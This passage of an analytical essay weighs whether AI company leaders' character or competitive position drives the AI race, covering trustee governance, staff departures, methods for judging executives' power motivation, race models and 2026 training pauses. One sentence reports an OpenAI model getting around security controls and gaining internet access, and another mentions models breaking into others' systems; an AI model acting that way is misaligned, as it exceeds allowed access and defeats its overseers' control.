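Still, OpenAI's directors also had the law on their side. Microsoft and the staff defeated them without winning a vote, so rules about votes don't remove the danger. If Anthropic's trustees forced Amodei out and the other founders and most of the researchers threatened to follow him, the trustees would face the same choice between backing down and governing a company without them. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. His assurance would comfort an investor who feared a sudden dismissal more than someone who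 hopes the trust could carry one out.

The trustees have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. They include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, so staff and investors might find it harder to dismiss their judgement as amateurish. But in November 2026 one of the five seats had recently been empty, and another trustee, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined only in October. Anthropic also uses an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. None of this proves that the trustees would give way to the founders, and nobody will know until the trustees try to overrule them on an important decision.

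### Where the people who leave go

Even if leadership disputes don't reliably favour the most power-hungry leader, they could make companies less cautious by driving cautious people out. Suppose half of a company's senior staff are cautious, and each year 20% of the cautious staff and 10% of the others leave. If nobody replaces them, cautious people will make up 36% of the remaining senior staff after five years.

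Some departures fit this pattern. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. Ba, who led AI safety at xAI, also left. The departures of Sutskever and Anthropic's founders from OpenAI probably fit the pattern too.

But many people leave for other reasons. In a single week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of its protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Nolan reports that engineers blamed aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at falling behind on coding tests, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models at xAI, left because he thought all the labs were building the same thing and found it boring. Safety researchers who resign in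 protest get far more attention than people who resign for better pay, so news coverage probably makes those who leave seem more cautious as a group than they are.

A cautious person who moves between AI companies also stays in the industry. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic made OpenAI's staff slightly less cautious on average and Anthropic's slightly more so. Whether this makes the public safer depends on which company is ahead and whether a careful company can influence its rivals.

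Founding a new company adds a competitor, and Murati's Thinking Machines is at least the fourth that former OpenAI leaders have started. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who gave up their OpenAI seats when Altman returned, did not found a rival. In November 2023 they had more direct power over an AGI company than almost anyone else, and they lost all of it when they left the board.

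Several of those who did start companies gave themselves firmer legal control than Altman has at OpenAI, much as Cirne did at New Relic. They didn't necessarily want power more than Altman did. Someone who has watched a board collapse in four days, or lost an argument with a chief executive, might sensibly decide never to depend on other people's votes again. So a dispute can concentrate power whoever wins it, because the losers learn from it and have the money and reputation to start companies they control.

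## What can outsiders conclude about the character of AI company leaders?

The disputes at AI companies show what their leaders did, but nearly all of it could be explained by more than one motive. Personality tests might help, but the heads of large companies rarely agree to take them. According to the American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer*, top executives are very reluctant to answer surveys, particularly about narcissism, and those who did answer would be tempted to make themselves look good. Researchers have therefore tried to assess executives and politicians from a distance, using speeches, photographs, interviews and the opinions of people who know them.

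No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied any of these methods to the leaders of AI companies. The closest thing is commentary, such as an article from the business school IMD that warns about "dark" personalities in charge of AI but relies on a summary of research about chief executives in general.

### Scoring speeches

The psychologist David Winter scores speeches for the need for power much as David McClelland scored stories about pictures. Coders count each mention of forceful action, persuasion, control, unsolicited help, or concern about reputation, and divide by the length of the speech. *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?* (Winter, 2011) reports that power imagery in American presidents' first inaugural addresses correlated at .41 with historians' ratings of the president and at .55 with whether the country entered a war under him.

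Those correlations are large for personality research, and impressive for predictions based on a single speech. But Winter points out that a correlation of .41 accounts for only about 17% of the differences in historians' ratings. Also, a president who takes office when war is likely has good reason to talk about strength, whatever his personality.

Someone else may have written the speech, too. Jon Favreau wrote most of Barack Obama's major speeches, including the 2009 inaugural address. Winter replies that Obama chose a writer who could express his thoughts, and that the two passed the draft back and forth four or five times. An AI executive's essay may also include changes made by lawyers, publicists and a chatbot.

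A bigger problem is that the score depends heavily on the comparison group. In the table, a score of 50 is the group's average and 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Obama's speech | Compared with | Power images per 1,000 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing his candidacy, 2007 | Other major candidates' announcements | 11.24 | 47 |
| Accepting the nomination, 2008 | The other three nominees' acceptance speeches | 9.16 | 44 |
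| Inaugural address, 2009 | First inaugural addresses since 1901 | 13.78 | 71 |

Obama scores slightly below average for power motivation in two speeches and among the highest of any president in the third, although the number of power images changed much less. One reason is that John McCain, one of the four nominees in 2008, kept using the word "fight", which usually counts as power imagery. This raised the average, so the other three scored lower by comparison. Winter also considers whether Obama's motives really changed once he had won, or whether he played down power while he was campaigning.

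AI executives would be even harder to score, because power is part of what they talk about. Someone who warns that AI could let one company rule the world would probably use a lot of power imagery, whether they feared the idea or liked it. A fair test would compare them with other people discussing the same danger.

*Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes language models that can code stories for the needs for power, achievement and affiliation. The paper's supplement gives an agreement score of .92 for power, compared with an average of .75 for individual human coders in earlier research. Ring (2026), in *Motivational Computing*, warns that the model handles idioms and metaphors poorly, and advises researchers to keep checking its scores by hand. Such checks matter when scoring the words of executives who talk about races, moonshots and arms.

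Text can be coded accurately and still give an inaccurate picture of the speaker. When software inferred American legislators' personalities from text, its scores agreed poorly with other people's ratings of them, and its scores from interviews agreed poorly with its scores from floor speeches.

### Photographs, pay and LinkedIn profiles

*It's all about me*, a 2007 study of 111 chief executives of computer companies, introduced the best-known indirect measure of narcissism. The measure combined how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominent he was in press releases, how often he said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive.

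Five financial analysts rated the narcissism of 39 of these chief executives, and their ratings correlated strongly (.82) with the index. But the analysts worked from a very short definition, answered only one question about each man, and may have been reacting to the same publicity that the index counts.

Later researchers tested the index against a standard narcissism questionnaire. They asked 601 people to play the chief executive of a large company, choosing their photograph, pay and press releases, and then to fill in the questionnaire. The correlation between the index and the questionnaire was .26. Among 97 real managing directors in Germany it was .15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a correlation of .26, someone above average on the index has a 58% chance of being above average on the questionnaire, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

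The players' choices also changed with the company's invented profits. In the first group, people gave themselves more prominence after a good year, while the managing directors gave themselves more after a bad one. So an AI leader's score might change with the company's fortunes even if his character stayed the same. The pay gap would be especially misleading for a founder who owns billions of dollars in shares and can look modest by taking a tiny salary.

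In *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024) used LinkedIn profiles to measure narcissism among executives at large American companies. They counted the pictures executives posted of themselves and the words in their "About" sections (Fortune, 2024). This method covers people below the chief executive, who don't appear in annual reports. But an executive might also have a long profile because a publicist wrote it or because they are looking for a job.

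Pavlína Honsová and two colleagues combined 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives and found that the results depended strongly on how researchers had measured narcissism. Indirect measures gave inconsistent results and may capture something other than narcissism. Honsová says in *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, that researchers still lack an easy and reliable way to measure narcissism in top managers.

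### Ratings by observers

Researchers can also have trained observers watch videos of executives and complete personality questionnaires about them, a method described in *Videometric Measurement of Individual Characteristics in Difficult to Access Subject Pools* (2019). Aime (2016), who helped develop the method, argues that ratings by other people are more valid than self-reports and avoid people's tendency to flatter themselves. AI leaders have given hundreds of hours of interviews, so observers would have plenty of material.

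Raters can agree on how narcissistic a chief executive seems. Two psychologists who watched 76 interviews with 24 chief executives had an agreement score of .78. But they watched the same interviews, often with people who had media training, and could have agreed on a false impression. Their ratings correlated at .84 with the index of photographs and pay, while another team's video ratings correlated with it at only .40.

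Commentators who rely on general knowledge might judge character less accurately than observers who watch selected clips. Jeroen Joly notes that journalists and political experts often explain politicians' behaviour by their personalities, even though most of these experts have never met the politicians. Many commentators on AI leaders have never met them either.

People who work with a leader see how he behaves out of public view, but their opinion of one trait affects their opinion of the others. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combined 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of .44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership. The correlation was stronger when the same followers had rated both. Someone whose boss humiliated her may well decide that he is also vain, reckless and hungry for power, even though he may have only one of these traits.

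### Ten leaders are a small sample

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, tested ten AI company leaders and found that six were strongly power-seeking. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 26% to 88%. There would be less than a 2.5% chance of finding six or more if the true share were below 26%, or six or fewer if it were above 88%.

That interval includes 30%, so if 30% of comparable executives are strongly power-seeking, the AI leaders might be no different. But ten executives picked at random from that group would include six or more power-seekers only about 5% of the time. Another common formula, the Wilson interval, gives 31% to 83%, which just excludes 30%. The sample is too small to settle the question, since the answer depends on which formula we choose.

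Imperfect measurement makes conclusions about leaders' character even less reliable. Suppose a method correctly identifies 70% of power-seekers but also wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. If 30% of executives are power-seekers, the method will flag 42% of executives on average, and in a sample of ten it will flag at least six about 20% of the time.

Only about a dozen people lead frontier AI companies, so if we tested ten of them accurately, we would know almost exactly how many of the current leaders seek power. Somebody worried about a coup would want to know that. But the selection argument is about whether the race tends to produce such leaders, and for that purpose the ten are a sample of the people it could have produced. They also aren't independent cases, because several of them worked together at OpenAI and reacted to one another's decisions.

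### Compared with whom?

Whether six out of ten is high depends on the comparison group. Suppose strongly power-seeking people make up 10% of the general public, 30% of technology founders, and 50% of the people who could have led an AI company but didn't. Six out of ten would then be far above the rate for the public, perhaps above the rate for founders, and close to the rate for people who had the same opportunity.

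The last group is the right comparison for the selection argument as a whole. It includes researchers who turned down investors, deputies who never sought the top job, and founders who sold their companies or stepped aside. If they want power just as much as the leaders do, the race didn't select for wanting power. Other technology founders are the right comparison for the narrower claim that AGI attracts more extreme people than other ambitious projects.

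Methods for assessing people at a distance work worst on those who chose not to lead AI companies, the group that matters most. A scientist who decided in 2015 not to start a company has no annual report, few filmed interviews and no lawsuit that would make her emails public. Researchers could instead use material from before anyone was in charge, such as conference talks and blog posts from the early 2010s, when future leaders and those who later declined to lead were doing similar work. The sample would still be small, but the leaders' later fame couldn't have changed what they said or wrote. Anderson and colleagues did something similar when they traced people who had taken personality tests as students.

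### What one fight for control reveals

Without measurements of character, outsiders mostly judge AI leaders by what they do. A fight for control of a company looks like strong evidence that someone wants power, but how strong depends on how often people who don't especially want power also get into such fights.

Suppose 20 of 100 executives are strongly power-seeking, and that 80% of those 20 and 40% of the rest have been in a documented fight for control. That makes 16 power-seekers and 32 others. An executive with such a fight on record is therefore still probably not strongly power-seeking, though the chance that he is has risen from 20% to 33%.

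Now suppose that lawsuits bring more disputes to light, so that such records surface for 60% of the rest. That adds 48 people to the 16 power-seekers with such records, and the estimate rises only to 25%, even though the executive has done the same thing in both cases. This problem makes it hard to judge OpenAI's founders, whose 2017 negotiations are public largely because two of them ended up in court. Other companies' founders may have had equally bitter arguments that never became public.

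A second, unrelated fight would be new evidence and raise the first estimate from 33% to 50%. Several accounts of the same fight might make us more confident that it happened, but they wouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

Some actions would tell us more, such as signing a binding limit on one's own control when it could be avoided. Suppose that only 10% of strongly power-seeking executives would sign, compared with 40% of others. Someone who signs then has a 6% chance of being strongly power-seeking. Someone who refuses has a 27% chance, because most other executives refuse too. These numbers are invented, but it is probably much easier for a leader to show that he doesn't crave control than for outsiders to prove that he does.

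### Who supplies the evidence

Lawyers choose to show a jury the documents that hurt the other side. The emails may be genuine and still mislead, because lawyers have little reason to include months of ordinary cooperation. But in a trial, unlike a leak, the other side can produce the rest of the conversation and question the witness.

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to weigh testimony about a leader's honesty. According to the South African Sunday Times, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said Sam Altman misled or lied to others. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was asked in a recorded deposition whether she had thought Altman was honest by late 2023. After a long pause, she answered "Not always". Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman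 had been honest in all their direct dealings, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest.

Nearly all of these people had something at stake. Musk and Murati have started companies that compete with OpenAI, as has Ilya Sutskever, who testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. Achiam worked for OpenAI and Taylor chaired it. OpenAI's lawyers also cited the staff's letter supporting Altman's return in 2023, but many of the staff held shares. These interests don't prove that anyone lied. People often fall out with a leader because of how he behaved, so their grievance may result from the behavior they describe.

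Eight critical witnesses' accounts also aren't independent if the witnesses worked together, compared notes and remember the same few incidents. Honesty is a different trait from wanting power, and a scrupulously honest person can still want a great deal of it. Someone who tells everyone what they want to hear may only be trying to avoid an argument.

Leaks and magazine profiles have similar faults and fewer safeguards. People who talk to journalists mostly have a reason to, so contented engineers with nothing to report are left out. Some profiles quote acquaintances who apply psychiatric labels to an executive. An acquaintance can be a good witness to what the executive said or did, but readers would do better to ignore the label, which adds nothing to that account.

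Colleagues' memories of a founder also depend on whether the company succeeded. Documents written before anyone knew the outcome are therefore better evidence than later recollections, especially private documents that the writer had no reason to think a court would see.

Murati's September 2022 memo to Altman meets that standard better than most of the evidence. She wrote it before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the board tried to dismiss Altman, when she had no competing company, and she marked it as accessible only to him. She complained of "constant panic" about projects, people and goals, and of an approach that amounted to doing everything, and fast. The memo is good evidence that one senior colleague found OpenAI frantic under Altman, but we can infer little from it about whether he wanted power.

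## Is it the person or the position that drives AI leaders to race?

An AI race can become dangerous even if none of its leaders is power-hungry or reckless. A chief executive who wants to be careful may still cut back on safety if caution means losing to a rival.

### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this explanation, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

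A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, so they all choose the same safety, s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

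With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team still has a one in five chance of winning, the same as if all five chose complete safety, but the expected value of the race to each team falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2 to show the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
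|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams tends to make a disaster more likely. So does adding teams, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk in these examples, because a team that knows it is narrowly ahead has to cut corners to stay ahead.

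That effect of information is less robust than the rest. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace it partly to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. If luck also matters, a race is often safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, because teams that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

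All the teams in the original model have the same preferences and none enjoys risk, so ordinary preferences are enough to produce a dangerous race. But a leader's character can still matter through enmity, which may be high because he can't bear to lose, thinks his rival would become a dictator, or would lose billions of dollars. When five teams race without knowing anyone's capability, even their own, the chance of disaster is 60% at an enmity of 1, 20% at 0.5, and zero at 0.4 or below. If the race selected leaders with twice the usual enmity, it could therefore triple the danger.

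### Racing towards a loss

Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

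A larger catastrophe might not deter anyone from deploying AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows this with a model of two identical players. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying it costs 10. It has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The player who deploys can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, while a player who waits as the other deploys can expect −200. Each would rather deploy first, although both would have 0 if neither did. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, the figures become −330 and −400, and deploying is still better by 70.

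The result assumes the rival is about to deploy anyway. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the alternative to −130 is 0, and the case for holding back grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan notes that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins, both sides can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that racing isn't in the racers' own interest, partly because it makes their opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a leader who says the race leaves him no choice is mistaken, perhaps because he is overconfident or wants to be in charge.

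Tan also lets the players' beliefs differ, though not their appetite for risk. Suppose one player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%. It now expects −300 if it waits, so deploying is better by 170. Even if AGI were worth nothing, it would deploy, because its expected payoff from deploying would be −210. In what Tan calls the saviour's trap, such a player becomes more eager to go first the more it fears a catastrophe.

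In this version, the personal trait that speeds up the race is trust in one's own precautions, not a love of risk or power. This fits the "better us than them" reasoning of several AI founders better than it fits the idea of a risk-taker who dismisses the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive "otherwise responsible actors to cut corners".

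### Ordinary people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea on 338 people recruited online. The participants played companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved her forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

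Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. For someone who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before the race, the researchers measured each participant's risk tolerance with a choice of gambles. This measure didn't predict how often people chose Unsafe. People also chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

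A rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if her rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, although this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

This is good evidence that the position matters more than one personal trait, risk tolerance. But participants who chose Unsafe in the first round, before their rivals had done anything, tended to choose it more often later, so they seem to have differed from the others in some way that the gambles didn't measure. Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers did. So a race can put less careful people in front even if most of their behaviour is a response to rivals.

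The experiment has other limits. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned the analyses of rivals' moves and race position, and they warn that the associations they found may not be causal. The loser of the race faced no setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at little risk, whereas an AGI disaster would hurt losers as well. Participants were also given their positions without having to fight for them, so the experiment can show how the position affects people but not who would seek it.

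### What power does to people

A position can also change the person who holds it. Pressure from rivals should disappear when the rivals do, but a leader changed by power might keep taking risks even without competition.

Anderson and Galinsky (2006), in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, reported five studies that linked a sense of power to optimism about risks and to riskier behaviour. In some of them, they made people feel powerful, so the results can't be explained only by bold people acquiring power. People made to feel powerful were more inclined to have unprotected sex, for example. In a negotiation, people who felt more powerful revealed more about what they wanted, which a tough opponent could have exploited.

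Optimism about the risks, rather than confidence in one's own abilities, accounted for power's effect on risk-taking. If this holds for AI leaders, power would make them like Boris, the hypothetical chief executive who thinks his safety team exaggerates. Anderson and Galinsky also found that the effect was weaker when the powerful person felt a sense of responsibility.

This evidence only weakly supports conclusions about chief executives. The participants were students, though Insurance Journal's *Powerful People Take More Risks, Study Says* (2006) applied the findings to heads of state and CEOs. Feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is also quite different from running a company for ten years. The effect could be stronger in a chief executive whose staff constantly agree, or it could fade as the executive gets used to power.

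Direct replications of the five studies are hard to find, and a related finding has replicated poorly. Ranehill (2015) describes a study of 42 people in which holding an expansive "power pose" affected feelings of power and financial risk-taking. FORRT's *Power Posing*, an entry in a record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the result, of which two failed and one was mixed. In one of the failures, an expansive pose made people feel less powerful. These failures are a reason not to rely heavily on small studies of the same kind, though they don't refute Anderson and Galinsky, because striking a pose isn't the same as having power.

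Sam Altman has suggested that AGI affects the behavior of people competing to build it. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he wrote that it has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" and makes people do crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. In J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts people who try to use it. Altman explained that the ring was the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

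Altman's remark sounds like an argument for the position, since the ring works on almost everyone. It also fits selection, because some of Tolkien's characters refuse the ring, knowing what it would do to them, and leave it to others. The remark would also give Altman a good reason to want firm outside limits on his own authority. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* objected that he instead uses OpenAI's resources to fight efforts to put the company under democratic oversight.

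### Founders and appointed managers

If founders' characters drive the race, managers who rose through established companies should behave differently from founders when they face the same competition.

Google and OpenAI allow a nearly fair comparison between an appointed manager, Sundar Pichai, and a founder, Sam Altman, because each company has fallen behind the other. The two leaders reacted in much the same way. Google, under Pichai, declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's debut. Three years later, when Google's Gemini 3 was beating GPT-5 on important benchmarks, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI shelved work on advertising and shopping agents, temporarily transferred staff and held daily calls to improve ChatGPT faster.

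The newsletter also mentions that Google released another version of Gemini 3 after delays for safety evaluations. Google was doing well at the time, so this matches the experiment, in which players who were ahead tended to be more careful. This is a single case, though, and while a code red shows that a company badly wants a better product, it doesn't show how much safety the company will give up to get one.

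Satya Nadella, another appointed manager, took Microsoft into the race largely by financing OpenAI. An appointed manager may not need a founder's temperament to race if he can fund a founder who has it. If so, the founders' characters still matter even when appointed managers race.

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with money from his Chinese hedge fund, so he had less need than most founders to please outside investors. DeepSeek still released new models quickly. According to *AI Roundup 147*, it released an experimental model in September 2025 and two more within about three months. Investors' demands can't fully explain his behaviour, but rivalry, national ambition or curiosity could. DeepSeek also lets people download many of its models, which would be an odd choice for someone whose main aim was to control AI alone.

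Founders and appointed managers behaved alike only after the race had begun; before that, Google had held back its chatbot. Unusual people may have been needed only to start the race. A board that wants to compete will also probably appoint someone who wants to compete, so the managers' behaviour favours the position as an explanation, but less strongly than if companies had chosen their chief executives at random.

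### What the leaders did in 2026

In 2026 some leaders changed course, though their characters presumably stayed the same. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

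A fixed trait can't explain why the same man loosened a commitment to pause in February and then delayed training in November. Something about his circumstances or his view of the danger must have changed. The February policy ties a pause to having a lead, so the company's behaviour depends on its position.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, so Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress.

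OpenAI had already slowed down twice. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and gained access to the internet. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training that summer.

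These pauses count against the strongest version of the pressure argument, which holds that no company can slow down unless its rivals do too. They don't show that pressure is weak, because rivals aren't its only source. A company whose models have been breaking into other people's systems also has to worry about lawsuits and regulators. Anthropic's delay came 11 days after its stock-market listing raised $81.3 billion, when it had less need to impress investors with its speed.

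Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to the longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. That same day, a stockbroker recommended the shares and a major index added them, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. But if investors will tolerate a delay this easily, leaders have more freedom to slow down than they often claim.

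Calls for everyone to slow down are weaker evidence than pauses. After Amodei and Altman backed a slower pace in September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. He runs the chip-maker Nvidia, which earns less if AI companies train fewer models.

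Most of these opinions match the position of the speaker's company in the race. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the leaders, and Meta was trying to catch up. If every company stops for six months, a company that was three months ahead keeps its lead, so the head of a leading company who badly wants to win may favour a pause. Elon Musk fits this pattern less well, because he supported Amodei while his own company was behind. But a company that is behind also benefits if the leaders slow down and it doesn't.

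Several of the year's events therefore fit both explanations.

| What happened | How pressure could explain it | How a leader's wish for power could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Rivals might not have paused | It kept its freedom to act |
| OpenAI paused training | Incidents had made carrying on more costly | The pause protected the company's reputation and his job |
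| Amodei and Altman called for a general slowdown | Neither could easily slow down for long alone | A general slowdown would preserve their lead |
| Zuckerberg saw no need for one | Meta had ground to make up | He wanted to win |
| Anthropic delayed its next model | It had money and a strong position, so it could afford to | The delay gave Amodei more influence over future laws |

The last explanation in the table is rather strained. A leader who wanted above all to own the most powerful AI would be unlikely to stop first, with no promise that anyone else would. It seems more likely that the leader was worried and in a strong enough position to delay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer another possible motive, since in their model a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

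Their model also explains why leaders might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Leaders have no easier alternative, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

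Critics attribute the same requests to commercial self-interest, which does not require a love of power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of scaring people into accepting rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, has argued that a slowdown benefits the laboratories financially because each new model costs much more than the last.

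The details of a leader's proposal reveal more than support for slowing down does. Amodei wants Congress to let a regulator ban dangerous models, including Anthropic's, which would take decisions away from him. But he hasn't said how capable a company's models must be before the rules apply, and that threshold will determine how many of his smaller competitors the rules burden. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but didn't say what role government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A leader who wanted to keep control could accept their proposal more easily than Amodei's.

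### Changing the leaders or changing the race

Replacing leaders helps most if the problem is the kind of people selected to lead. Suppose that six in ten AI leaders are strongly power-seeking, and that 95% of power-seekers would cut corners in a close race, compared with 20% of other people. Replacing all the power-seekers with people who aren't would reduce the share of leaders who cut corners from 65% to 20%. If competition would instead push 85% of other people to cut corners, the same change would reduce the share only from 91% to 85%.

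In that second case, ending the race would achieve much more. Suppose that without competition, 60% of power-seekers and 10% of other people would still cut corners. The table shows the share of leaders who would cut corners.

| | Present leaders | Leaders who aren't power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 91% | 85% |
| The race ends | 40% | 10% |

Character makes a difference of 6 percentage points during the race and 30 afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how leaders can behave similarly under pressure without being similar people. Their differences might show only once the pressure was gone.

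Sharing the prize can change the race. In the earlier example from Tan's model, suppose the winner had to give half of AGI's value to the other player. The player who deployed first would expect −170 and the player who waited −160, so neither would want to deploy first. This would satisfy someone racing for money or out of fear of being left with nothing, but not Clara, the hypothetical chief executive who wants to own the most powerful AI, because half of the money wouldn't give her any control.

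Another way to ease competitive pressure is to have fewer companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to two can reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to zero. But mergers would leave more power with the few people still in charge, who are the wrong people to have it if the selection argument is right.

Limits on what any leader can do alone would help whether the person or the position drives the race. If a chief executive can't waive a safety test, a power-hungry one can't skip it to get ahead, and a careful one can't skip it under pressure from investors. The limits would have to apply to every serious competitor, or the companies that accepted them would fall behind. Someone outside the company would also need to be able to enforce them against the wishes of its staff and investors, which OpenAI's board could not do in 2023.
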